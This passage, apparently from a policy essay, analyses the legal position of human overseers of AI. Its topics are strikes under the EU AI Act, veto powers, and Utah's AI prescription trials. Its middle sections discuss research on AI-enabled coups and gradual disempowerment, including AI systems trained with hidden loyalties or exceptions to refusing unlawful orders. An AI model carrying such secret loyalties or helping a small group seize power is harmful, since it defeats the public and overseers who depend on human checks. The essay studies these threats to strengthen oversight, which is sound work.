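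| Southern drivers, 2016–17 | Almost nobody | No trains | Pay rise and a qualified promise |

Training time helped the controllers in all four of their disputes. An American controller usually needs two or three years to qualify fully and must learn a particular stretch of airspace, so even an experienced colleague from another city cannot step in immediately. But the government still won in 1981, and training time mostly affected how much it lost in doing so, because it had supervisors who knew the work and could limit flights to what its remaining staff could handle.

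Southern's guards and drivers objected to the same change, but only the drivers could stop every train. The rule on whether a train could run without them therefore mattered more than the strength of the safety argument. Public support also affected how harshly employers were willing to respond. Reagan and the Spanish government could take drastic steps against unpopular strikers, while in 2019 many people blamed politicians for not paying the controllers.

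Before a dispute, a union can try to strengthen its position by insisting on proper licences and a guaranteed post, and the employer can prepare by training supervisors. France requires a minimum service during air traffic control strikes, and has added a rule that each controller who plans to strike must say so in advance. Managers then know how many controllers will be working and can cancel flights early enough to avoid stranding passengers.

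### If AI overseers went on strike

Suppose that in November 2028 the five recruiters trained to oversee the logistics company's screener go on strike for higher pay. Their union has called the strike, and their collective agreement has expired. If Wojdyło is right that Article 26 of the AI Act obliges deployers to provide oversight, the company cannot lawfully keep using the screener unless someone else oversees it.

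How soon a company would have to stop its CV screener during a strike depends on the provider's instructions. The company would have to stop it on the first morning if someone must watch the rejections as they go out, but could run it for several days before missing a check if someone must reread fifty rejected CVs a week. A provider could therefore make its product less vulnerable to strikes by choosing occasional review, as long as this satisfied Article 14.

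Managers can fill in for striking overseers if they meet Article 26's conditions, and the Act requires no licence or minimum hours of training. In an earlier example, a new overseer needed fifteen working days, compared with two or three years for a controller. A company that expected a strike could train six managers in the month before and keep the screener running throughout.

National strike law may limit whom it can use:

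- France forbids employers to replace strikers with agency workers or new temporary staff, but they can generally reassign existing employees.
- Germany bars agency workers from doing strikers' jobs.
- Spain forbids outside replacements, and its courts also restrict moving staff from other posts to cover for strikers.
- The United States lets private employers hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay.

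A company might also try to use software to reduce a strike's effect. In 2017, Spain's Constitutional Court ruled that the broadcaster Telemadrid had not violated the right to strike when non-striking staff used other available equipment to show a football match. By that reasoning, an employer may sometimes use technology in this way. But the logistics company could not give the overseers' job to a second AI system, because Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to natural persons. Article 26 would not prevent software from doing the work of striking warehouse clerks under proper oversight.

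The company's lawyers might argue that the oversight requirement justifies restricting the strike. The ILO's committee accepts restrictions that are necessary to comply with "statutory safety requirements", and has accepted a law that kept staff at work to protect machinery and prevent accidents. The recruiters could reasonably answer that a CV screener harms nobody once it is off, unlike a mine, which may flood if nobody stays to run the pumps. The company can obey the AI Act by switching the screener off and reading the CVs by hand.

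No court appears to have ruled on a strike by AI overseers, on whether their work counts as a statutory safety requirement, or on whether Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to stop a system during a strike. Rulings on Article 26 are unlikely before the Act's high-risk rules apply.

### Hospitals and power grids

Hospitals and electricity are both on the ILO's list of essential services, but AI overseers in either may still have a right to strike, because stopping an AI system does not always stop the service. Suppose a hospital uses software to rank emergency patients by urgency. If nurses can still assess patients themselves, a strike by the software's overseers might lengthen the queue without putting lives in clear and imminent danger. If the nurses are the overseers and walk out of the department altogether, the usual rules for a hospital nurses' strike apply.

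A power grid leaves less room for error because operators must balance supply and demand every second. If engineers can return to conventional controls, a government would struggle to justify banning strikes by the people who oversee the AI. The case for a ban is strong if the grid can no longer run without the AI and the AI cannot run safely without its overseers.

A grid company that stops practising manual control therefore becomes more dependent on its engineers, which strengthens both their leverage and the government's case for forbidding them to strike. Under *Ognevenko*, a European government would need solid evidence of danger to justify a complete ban. A court might reasonably ask for the company's plan for an AI failure, since a power company should have one anyway.

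Minimum service rules could leave even less room to strike. A control room with two overseers on each of three daily shifts fills 42 places a week. If the law required one person per shift, 21 of those places could be empty during a strike. If the company normally had only one overseer per shift, all 21 places would have to be filled, and nobody could strike. The rule would benefit employers with very lean staffing, which is a good reason to let a union and an independent body help set the minimum.

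Uniformed drone operators cannot bargain this way because the law bans military unions and strikes. Civilian federal employees who review AI decisions on disability benefits fall under the same strike ban as the controllers. A private contractor's employees doing similar work may be able to strike, though the contractor can usually bring in replacements.

### Pay, politics and refusing one task

Overseers who strike for better pay have the strongest legal position, provided they follow the national rules on ballots, notice and existing agreements. In Germany, for example, a strike must normally aim at a collective agreement that a union could sign with the employer. The five recruiters could strike for an agreement on oversight staffing, but probably not to make parliament ban CV-screening AI.

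A strike against the government's policies is much less legally protected. Novitz (2017) explains in *The Restricted Right to Strike* that purely political strikes fall outside the ILO's principles, but that unions should be able to hold protest strikes against economic and social policy. This distinction is hard to apply. If overseers at a benefits agency stopped work because a new system would cut both their jobs and claimants' payments, their protest would be both political and occupational. They could expect little protection if they stopped work to bring down the government.

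National law is often narrower than the ILO's principles. British law leaves most political strikes unprotected, according to the ILO survey. South Africa protects strikes over workers' broader social and economic interests if a registered union gives notice and first looks for another solution. Finland has traditionally allowed political strikes but has limited them to 24 hours since 2024.

Refusing a single task can be legally riskier than a full strike. The recruiters might, for example, keep interviewing candidates but refuse to oversee the screener. South Africa's definition of a strike includes a partial refusal to work, but in Angola workers can be disciplined for collectively changing their working methods without refusing to work. In the United States, private-sector employees who refuse part of their job but keep doing the rest generally lose the protection that strikers have.

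British courts let an employer withhold all pay for a partial refusal. In *Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets* (1989), a housing officer taking part in union action refused to answer enquiries from elected councillors for about five weeks but did the rest of his work. Clearing the backlog took him a few hours. The council had warned staff that it would treat partial work as voluntary, and the Court of Appeal held that it owed him nothing for the whole period. British recruiters who refused only to oversee an AI screener could therefore lose as much pay as if they had gone on strike, while still doing most of their work.

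The overseers could instead keep checking the CV screener's work, but do it exactly as the instructions require. If each CV took ten minutes instead of one, a long queue of applications would soon build up. In 1972, the Court of Appeal held that British railway workers who followed their rule book in order to disrupt trains had broken their contracts. AI overseers would have a better defence in the EU, because the AI Act is meant to make oversight effective, and rushed checks could defeat that purpose. But if their union offered faster checks in return for a pay rise, the employer would have strong evidence that the slowdown was industrial action.

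## The case for and against giving overseers a veto

Employers and governments can overrule or replace most overseers, and in vital services they can often forbid them to strike. Lawmakers could instead give overseers a veto that holds. The most ambitious argument for doing so comes from research on dictatorships and coups rather than from workplace law. It has five premises:

1. Rulers and owners have held back because they needed many people's cooperation.
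2. AI can remove that need.
3. Reserving some acts for humans by law would restore part of it.
4. Enough of the people in those roles would refuse when it mattered.
5. Their refusal would last long enough to make a difference.

### Rulers who need people

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that a ruler's power depends on the obedience of officials, soldiers and workers, who can withdraw it. One of his examples is the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, when rebel troops seized Berlin. Workers went on strike and civil servants ignored the plotters' orders. The central bank reportedly refused to pay the plotters without an authorised official's signature, and no such official would sign. The putsch collapsed within days.

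Many brutal rulers have nevertheless stayed in power for decades, because they needed only enough soldiers and police to control everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points to states that live mainly on oil revenue, where rulers can ignore citizens more easily and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. These cases weaken Sharp's theory as a general account of power, but they support a more modest version of the premise, that rulers who need fewer people have less reason to please the public.

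### What AI changes

Kulveit and colleagues argue that soldiers and police restrain a government because they can refuse particular orders, and may overthrow it or let others do so if it antagonises them too much. Machines that do the surveillance and fighting would weaken both restraints. This could happen without anyone planning it. Governments and companies would adopt AI because it is cheaper or because their rivals have it, and people would lose influence as a result.

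*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a small group could seize power using AI systems loyal only to it, which would do work that earlier plotters needed soldiers and officials to do. Davidson discusses the paper on the AI safety podcast AXRP, in the episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

An overseer's veto would help more against a coup than against a gradual loss of influence. This is because a coup involves orders that the overseer might recognise and refuse, while a gradual loss may consist of thousands of decisions that each look reasonable, such as automating one more benefits office.

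*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. People who saw their influence shrinking might interrupt that progress through elections or regulation, well before their rulers could do without them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this difficult, because a country that holds back may fall behind those that don't. Their argument is more convincing for armies than for benefits offices, which have no foreign rivals.

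AI systems could also refuse unlawful orders if developers trained them to, and every copy would then refuse at once. But whoever controls the training could remove that behaviour or hide an exception in it. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers.

### Whether a law can restore the need

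Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions as one remedy, but expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. Companies gain more by getting round a rule when it is expensive to follow.

A legal requirement for human approval is also a weaker check than a practical need for people's cooperation. The plotters of 1920 could not run the country without its civil servants. If a future government's software can make payments or launch drones without a signature, the signature is needed only because a law requires it, and a government ready to seize power is probably ready to break that law.

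Engineers could build the requirement into the machine, so that it will not act until two people from separate organisations have entered their keys. The plotters would then need time and more accomplices to rewrite the software. Even without such a lock, a judge or soldier who received an order without the legally required signature would have a simple sign that something was wrong.

### Who would refuse, and what they would refuse

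People can refuse orders they think are wrong. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament during the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, and the coup failed soon afterwards. But overseers often miss what a machine is doing wrong, and many people obey orders they dislike. Employers and governments also choose the overseers, and a manager who promotes only compliant reviewers will have few others left after ten years.

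The argument does not require most overseers to be brave, though. If a plan needs 20 separate signatures, and each signatory is independently 5 per cent likely to refuse, the chance that at least one refuses is about 64 per cent. A ruler who cannot tell in advance which of them it will be may decide not to give the order. (This assumes that the ruler can't simply replace whoever refuses.)

People may also refuse the wrong things. Kim Davis, an elected county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences in 2015 after the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry. The law required a clerk to issue the licences, and she used that role to deny people a constitutional right. A judge jailed her for contempt, and her deputies issued licences while she was in jail. A general power to refuse would cover both Davis and the KGB officers, so lawmakers would have to decide which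 grounds for refusal are valid.

### How long a refusal must last

General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in May 1989. The Chinese authorities removed and later imprisoned him, and his army entered the city under other officers. His refusal was brave, but it did not prevent the massacre. The US government also won the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike, although it could not fully replace the strikers for years.

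A refusal can succeed even if it is temporary. It may give a court time to issue an order, or persuade other officials that they are not alone. Against an employer, it may only have to last until a deadline passes.

Suppose that when someone tries to misuse an automated system, there is a 70 per cent chance that the law still requires a human to approve the decision. Suppose also that this person has a 60 per cent chance of recognising the misuse, that she refuses half the time when she recognises it, and that her refusal lasts long enough 40 per cent of the time. The veto would then work in about 8 per cent of cases, or about 17 per cent if better legal protection doubled the chance that her refusal lasts. These numbers are invented, but they show that a safeguard can be weak when it depends on several steps, even if each step is plausible. If the misuse is a coup, an 8 per cent chance of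 stopping it may still be worth a good deal of inconvenience.

### What a working veto would cost

Even an effective veto might be a bad idea, because it could let unelected people block lawful policy. Utah had a mild version of this argument in 2026. The state lets some companies test AI that renews or issues prescriptions, work that normally needs a licensed practitioner. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to immediately suspend a trial in which the company Doctronic was using AI to renew existing prescriptions. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement allowing the trial only after the system went live.

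Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed its letter. State officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They pointed out that the legislature had created the testing programme, that the board's role was advisory, and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also objected that the board had acted by letter rather than in a public meeting.

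The board knew more about medicine, but the officials were carrying out a law that elected representatives had passed. If the board had held a veto, 11 people could have stopped the trial without persuading any legislator. But legislators can create a veto by law and repeal it later, as they do with many powers of courts and regulators. The democratic objection is therefore strongest when the holders of a veto can use it for any reason and nobody can review its use.

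Delay can also cause deaths. Fortune (2026) reports that Utah officials wanted to prevent lapses in medication and reduce doctors' workload, especially in rural areas where clinicians are stretched. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for someone to approve a renewal may be worse off than one whose renewal nobody checked.

Whether an overseer should stop a system she doubts depends on the harm from stopping a working system and the harm from leaving a faulty one running. Suppose a hospital's AI saves B more lives a day than the fallback if it works properly, and H fewer if it has a fault. If the overseer thinks the chance of a fault is p, stopping the AI saves lives on average when p is greater than B ÷ (B + H). With B at 1 and H at 4, she should stop it once she thinks a fault is more than 20 per cent likely. She would then fairly often stop a system that was working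 properly, and the hospital would have to accept that.

A small group could also use a veto for private gain. In the earlier example, a refusal by all five of a logistics company's trained overseers cost the company €120,000, so it might pay each of them up to €24,000 to avoid one. A port that lost €1 million a day over the same fifteen working days might pay each of five overseers up to €3 million. Professions can also benefit from keeping a requirement for their own signature. The Utah board warned against letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety, but doctors may also lose income when a renewal no longer needs a doctor, though their medical concerns may still be sincere and correct.

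### A narrower veto

Supporters can meet many of these objections by limiting the veto. The law could let an overseer refuse only on listed grounds, such as strong evidence of unlawful harm, but not to seek higher pay. She would have to publish her reasons and accept a quick appeal. If a tribunal had to rule within three days, a mistaken halt of the CV screener would cost the logistics company at most €24,000, at €8,000 a day. In military and police cases, the reasons would need to go confidentially to a judge or a parliamentary committee.

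The same limits make the veto less useful against a government. An overseer who can refuse only on listed grounds may be unable to refuse an order that is lawful but dangerous to democracy. An appeal also turns her veto into a delay, and a government that appoints the tribunal may win every time. An independent court is much better, because her refusal then brings the dispute before judges whom the government cannot easily dismiss. A three-day delay would hardly affect a policy pursued for years, but it could matter during a coup, since those of 1920 and 1991 each lasted less than a week.

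### Drafting choices

Lawmakers can strengthen an overseer's position without giving her the last word on everything.

| Rule | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens until a human approves | Absence or silence blocks the decision | Harmless decisions wait too |
| Punishment for an honest refusal has no legal effect | Refusing no longer risks the overseer's job | Careless overseers are harder to remove |
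| A minimum number of overseers on duty | Each has more time, and fewer refusals cause a halt | Wages, especially for small firms |
| Only an outside body may order a restart | A manager cannot undo a stop | False alarms last longer |
| Overseers can jointly refer a system to a regulator | The employer no longer judges the dispute alone | The system may keep running meanwhile |

A halt by default, or sign-off power, gives the overseer the most leverage. It suits decisions that are few and hard to reverse, such as removing a student from an exam. If it applied to thousands of routine decisions a day, it would encourage employers to demand very fast approvals.

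Protecting overseers from reprisal is probably the most worthwhile measure, because it places little burden on an employer unless an overseer refuses approval. The protection should cover transfers and lost promotions as well as dismissal. People would argue over what counts as "honest", but courts already handle similar questions about whistleblowers.

Staffing minimums can greatly increase overseers' leverage. Suppose a company has eight trained overseers, each independently 10 per cent likely to refuse on a given day. If the law requires only one on duty, work halts only if all eight refuse, a 1 in 100 million chance. If it requires seven, two refusals are enough, and the chance rises to about 19 per cent. A company could protect itself by training a few more people, which would also help it cover for illness.

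A rule that only an outside body may order a restart would stop a manager from switching the screener back on after five minutes. But if overseers raised ten false alarms a year and an inspector took three days to rule on each, the logistics company would lose €240,000. The law could cut that loss to €80,000 by letting the company restart the screener after one day if no inspector had ruled by then.

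A collective right of referral would be gentler than a veto. The law might let a third of the overseers require the regulator to decide within two weeks whether a system can continue. None of them would have to disobey a manager, and acting together would make it harder to single out any one of them. To stop them from trading the referral for a pay rise, the law could forbid them to withdraw it. But regulators are part of the state, so this right would work better against a company than against the government.

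### Oversight by institutions

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm publicly before using it, as part of a wider shift from oversight by individuals to oversight by institutions. This answers the democratic objection fairly well, because the people who can refuse an algorithm are also accountable for their decision.

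Green's approach does less to restrain the institution itself. If a government controls both the agency and the approval, there may be nobody outside it who can refuse. An approval can also become outdated as people find new uses for the system. A law could both require public approval before the system starts and give overseers a protected right to send it back for review when they see something the approval did not cover.

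Utah already does something similar. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a rule for one company for a limited time, but only if the agency that regulates the field also signs, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Outside clinicians review medical proposals, and the state publishes the agreements and can end them at any time. The legislature gets a yearly report but does not approve each trial, so public control is weaker than Green wants. The Medical Licensing Board has since set up a working group that meets the office regularly and comments on proposals, which gives the board a better chance to be heard but not a veto.

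### Utah's shrinking role for doctors

In the Utah trials, a doctor must at first approve each of the AI's prescriptions before it goes out. If the AI performs well enough, doctors check its prescriptions after it has issued them, and eventually they check only a sample.

| Trial | Approval beforehand | Review of every case afterwards | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | Soon after issue | Random sample |
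| Legion Health, renewals | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | 100 patients | 500 patients, daily | Weekly sample |

The figures for Legion come from the Utah Department of Commerce. The department also requires doctors to agree with the AI in more than 98 per cent of cases in the first stage and more than 99 per cent in the second. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives Nolla's schedule. The AI policy office's general schedule for such trials is different. Two doctors first approve each prescription, then reviews become weekly, and finally monthly checks cover at least 10 per cent of prescriptions.

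The main reason for reducing the doctors' role is that their time is scarce. If they almost always agree with the AI about a simple acne cream, they can do more good by seeing patients with possible skin cancer. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its AI's recommendations in real cases. Utah's companies must meet set standards and get the state's approval before each step, whereas a fixed timetable would be reckless. They must also return to full human review immediately after a severe adverse event.

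The standards have weaknesses too. If no serious error occurs in 250 cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1.2 per cent, by the usual statistical rule of thumb of 3 divided by the number of cases. For 100 cases it is 3 per cent. That may be tolerable for acne cream, but less so for a medicine that controls heart rhythm. (Utah has removed one such drug, flecainide, from Doctronic's list. It also changed the agreement so that each group of medicines needs its own 250 prescriptions, instead of 250 in total.)

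Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. A tired doctor who approves everything makes the AI look better and brings forward the end of full review, while a doctor who wants to keep the work has a reason to disagree more often. Utah could reduce both problems by having doctors assess some cases without seeing the AI's answer first. Early data that the state showed the board suggested that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which is a more useful comparison than the agreement rate alone.

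The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Doctors also lose almost all their leverage. Suppose a company issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and each review takes five minutes. If two doctors must approve each prescription, the reviews take about 167 hours a month, and no prescriptions go out if the doctors refuse. Checking a 10 per cent sample takes one doctor about eight hours. If that doctor refuses, the company has weeks to find another while prescriptions continue.

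Doctors and pharmacists keep some power in the later stages. Every prescription goes out under the licence of a named doctor, who could presumably withdraw permission to use it and stop the system until the company found a replacement. That doctor is also professionally responsible for prescriptions that no human read beforehand. Pharmacists can refer any AI renewal back to a doctor at the company. They often work for a different business, in which case the AI company can't discipline or replace them, but they can question only the prescriptions they receive.

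The original sign-off rule was also easier to remove than it looked. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it did not plan to intervene. A profession whose leverage depends on a legal requirement could therefore lose that leverage through an agreement between a company and two state offices.

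Reducing human oversight as a system becomes more accurate makes sense when the human is there to catch errors, because there are fewer to catch. It works poorly when the human is there to restrain whoever controls the system. Software that identifies protesters with 99.9 per cent accuracy is more useful to an abusive government than software that is often wrong, so a rule that removed the human at that point would remove the restraint when it mattered most. The EU's rule that only a human may close a platform worker's account applies however accurate the software becomes.
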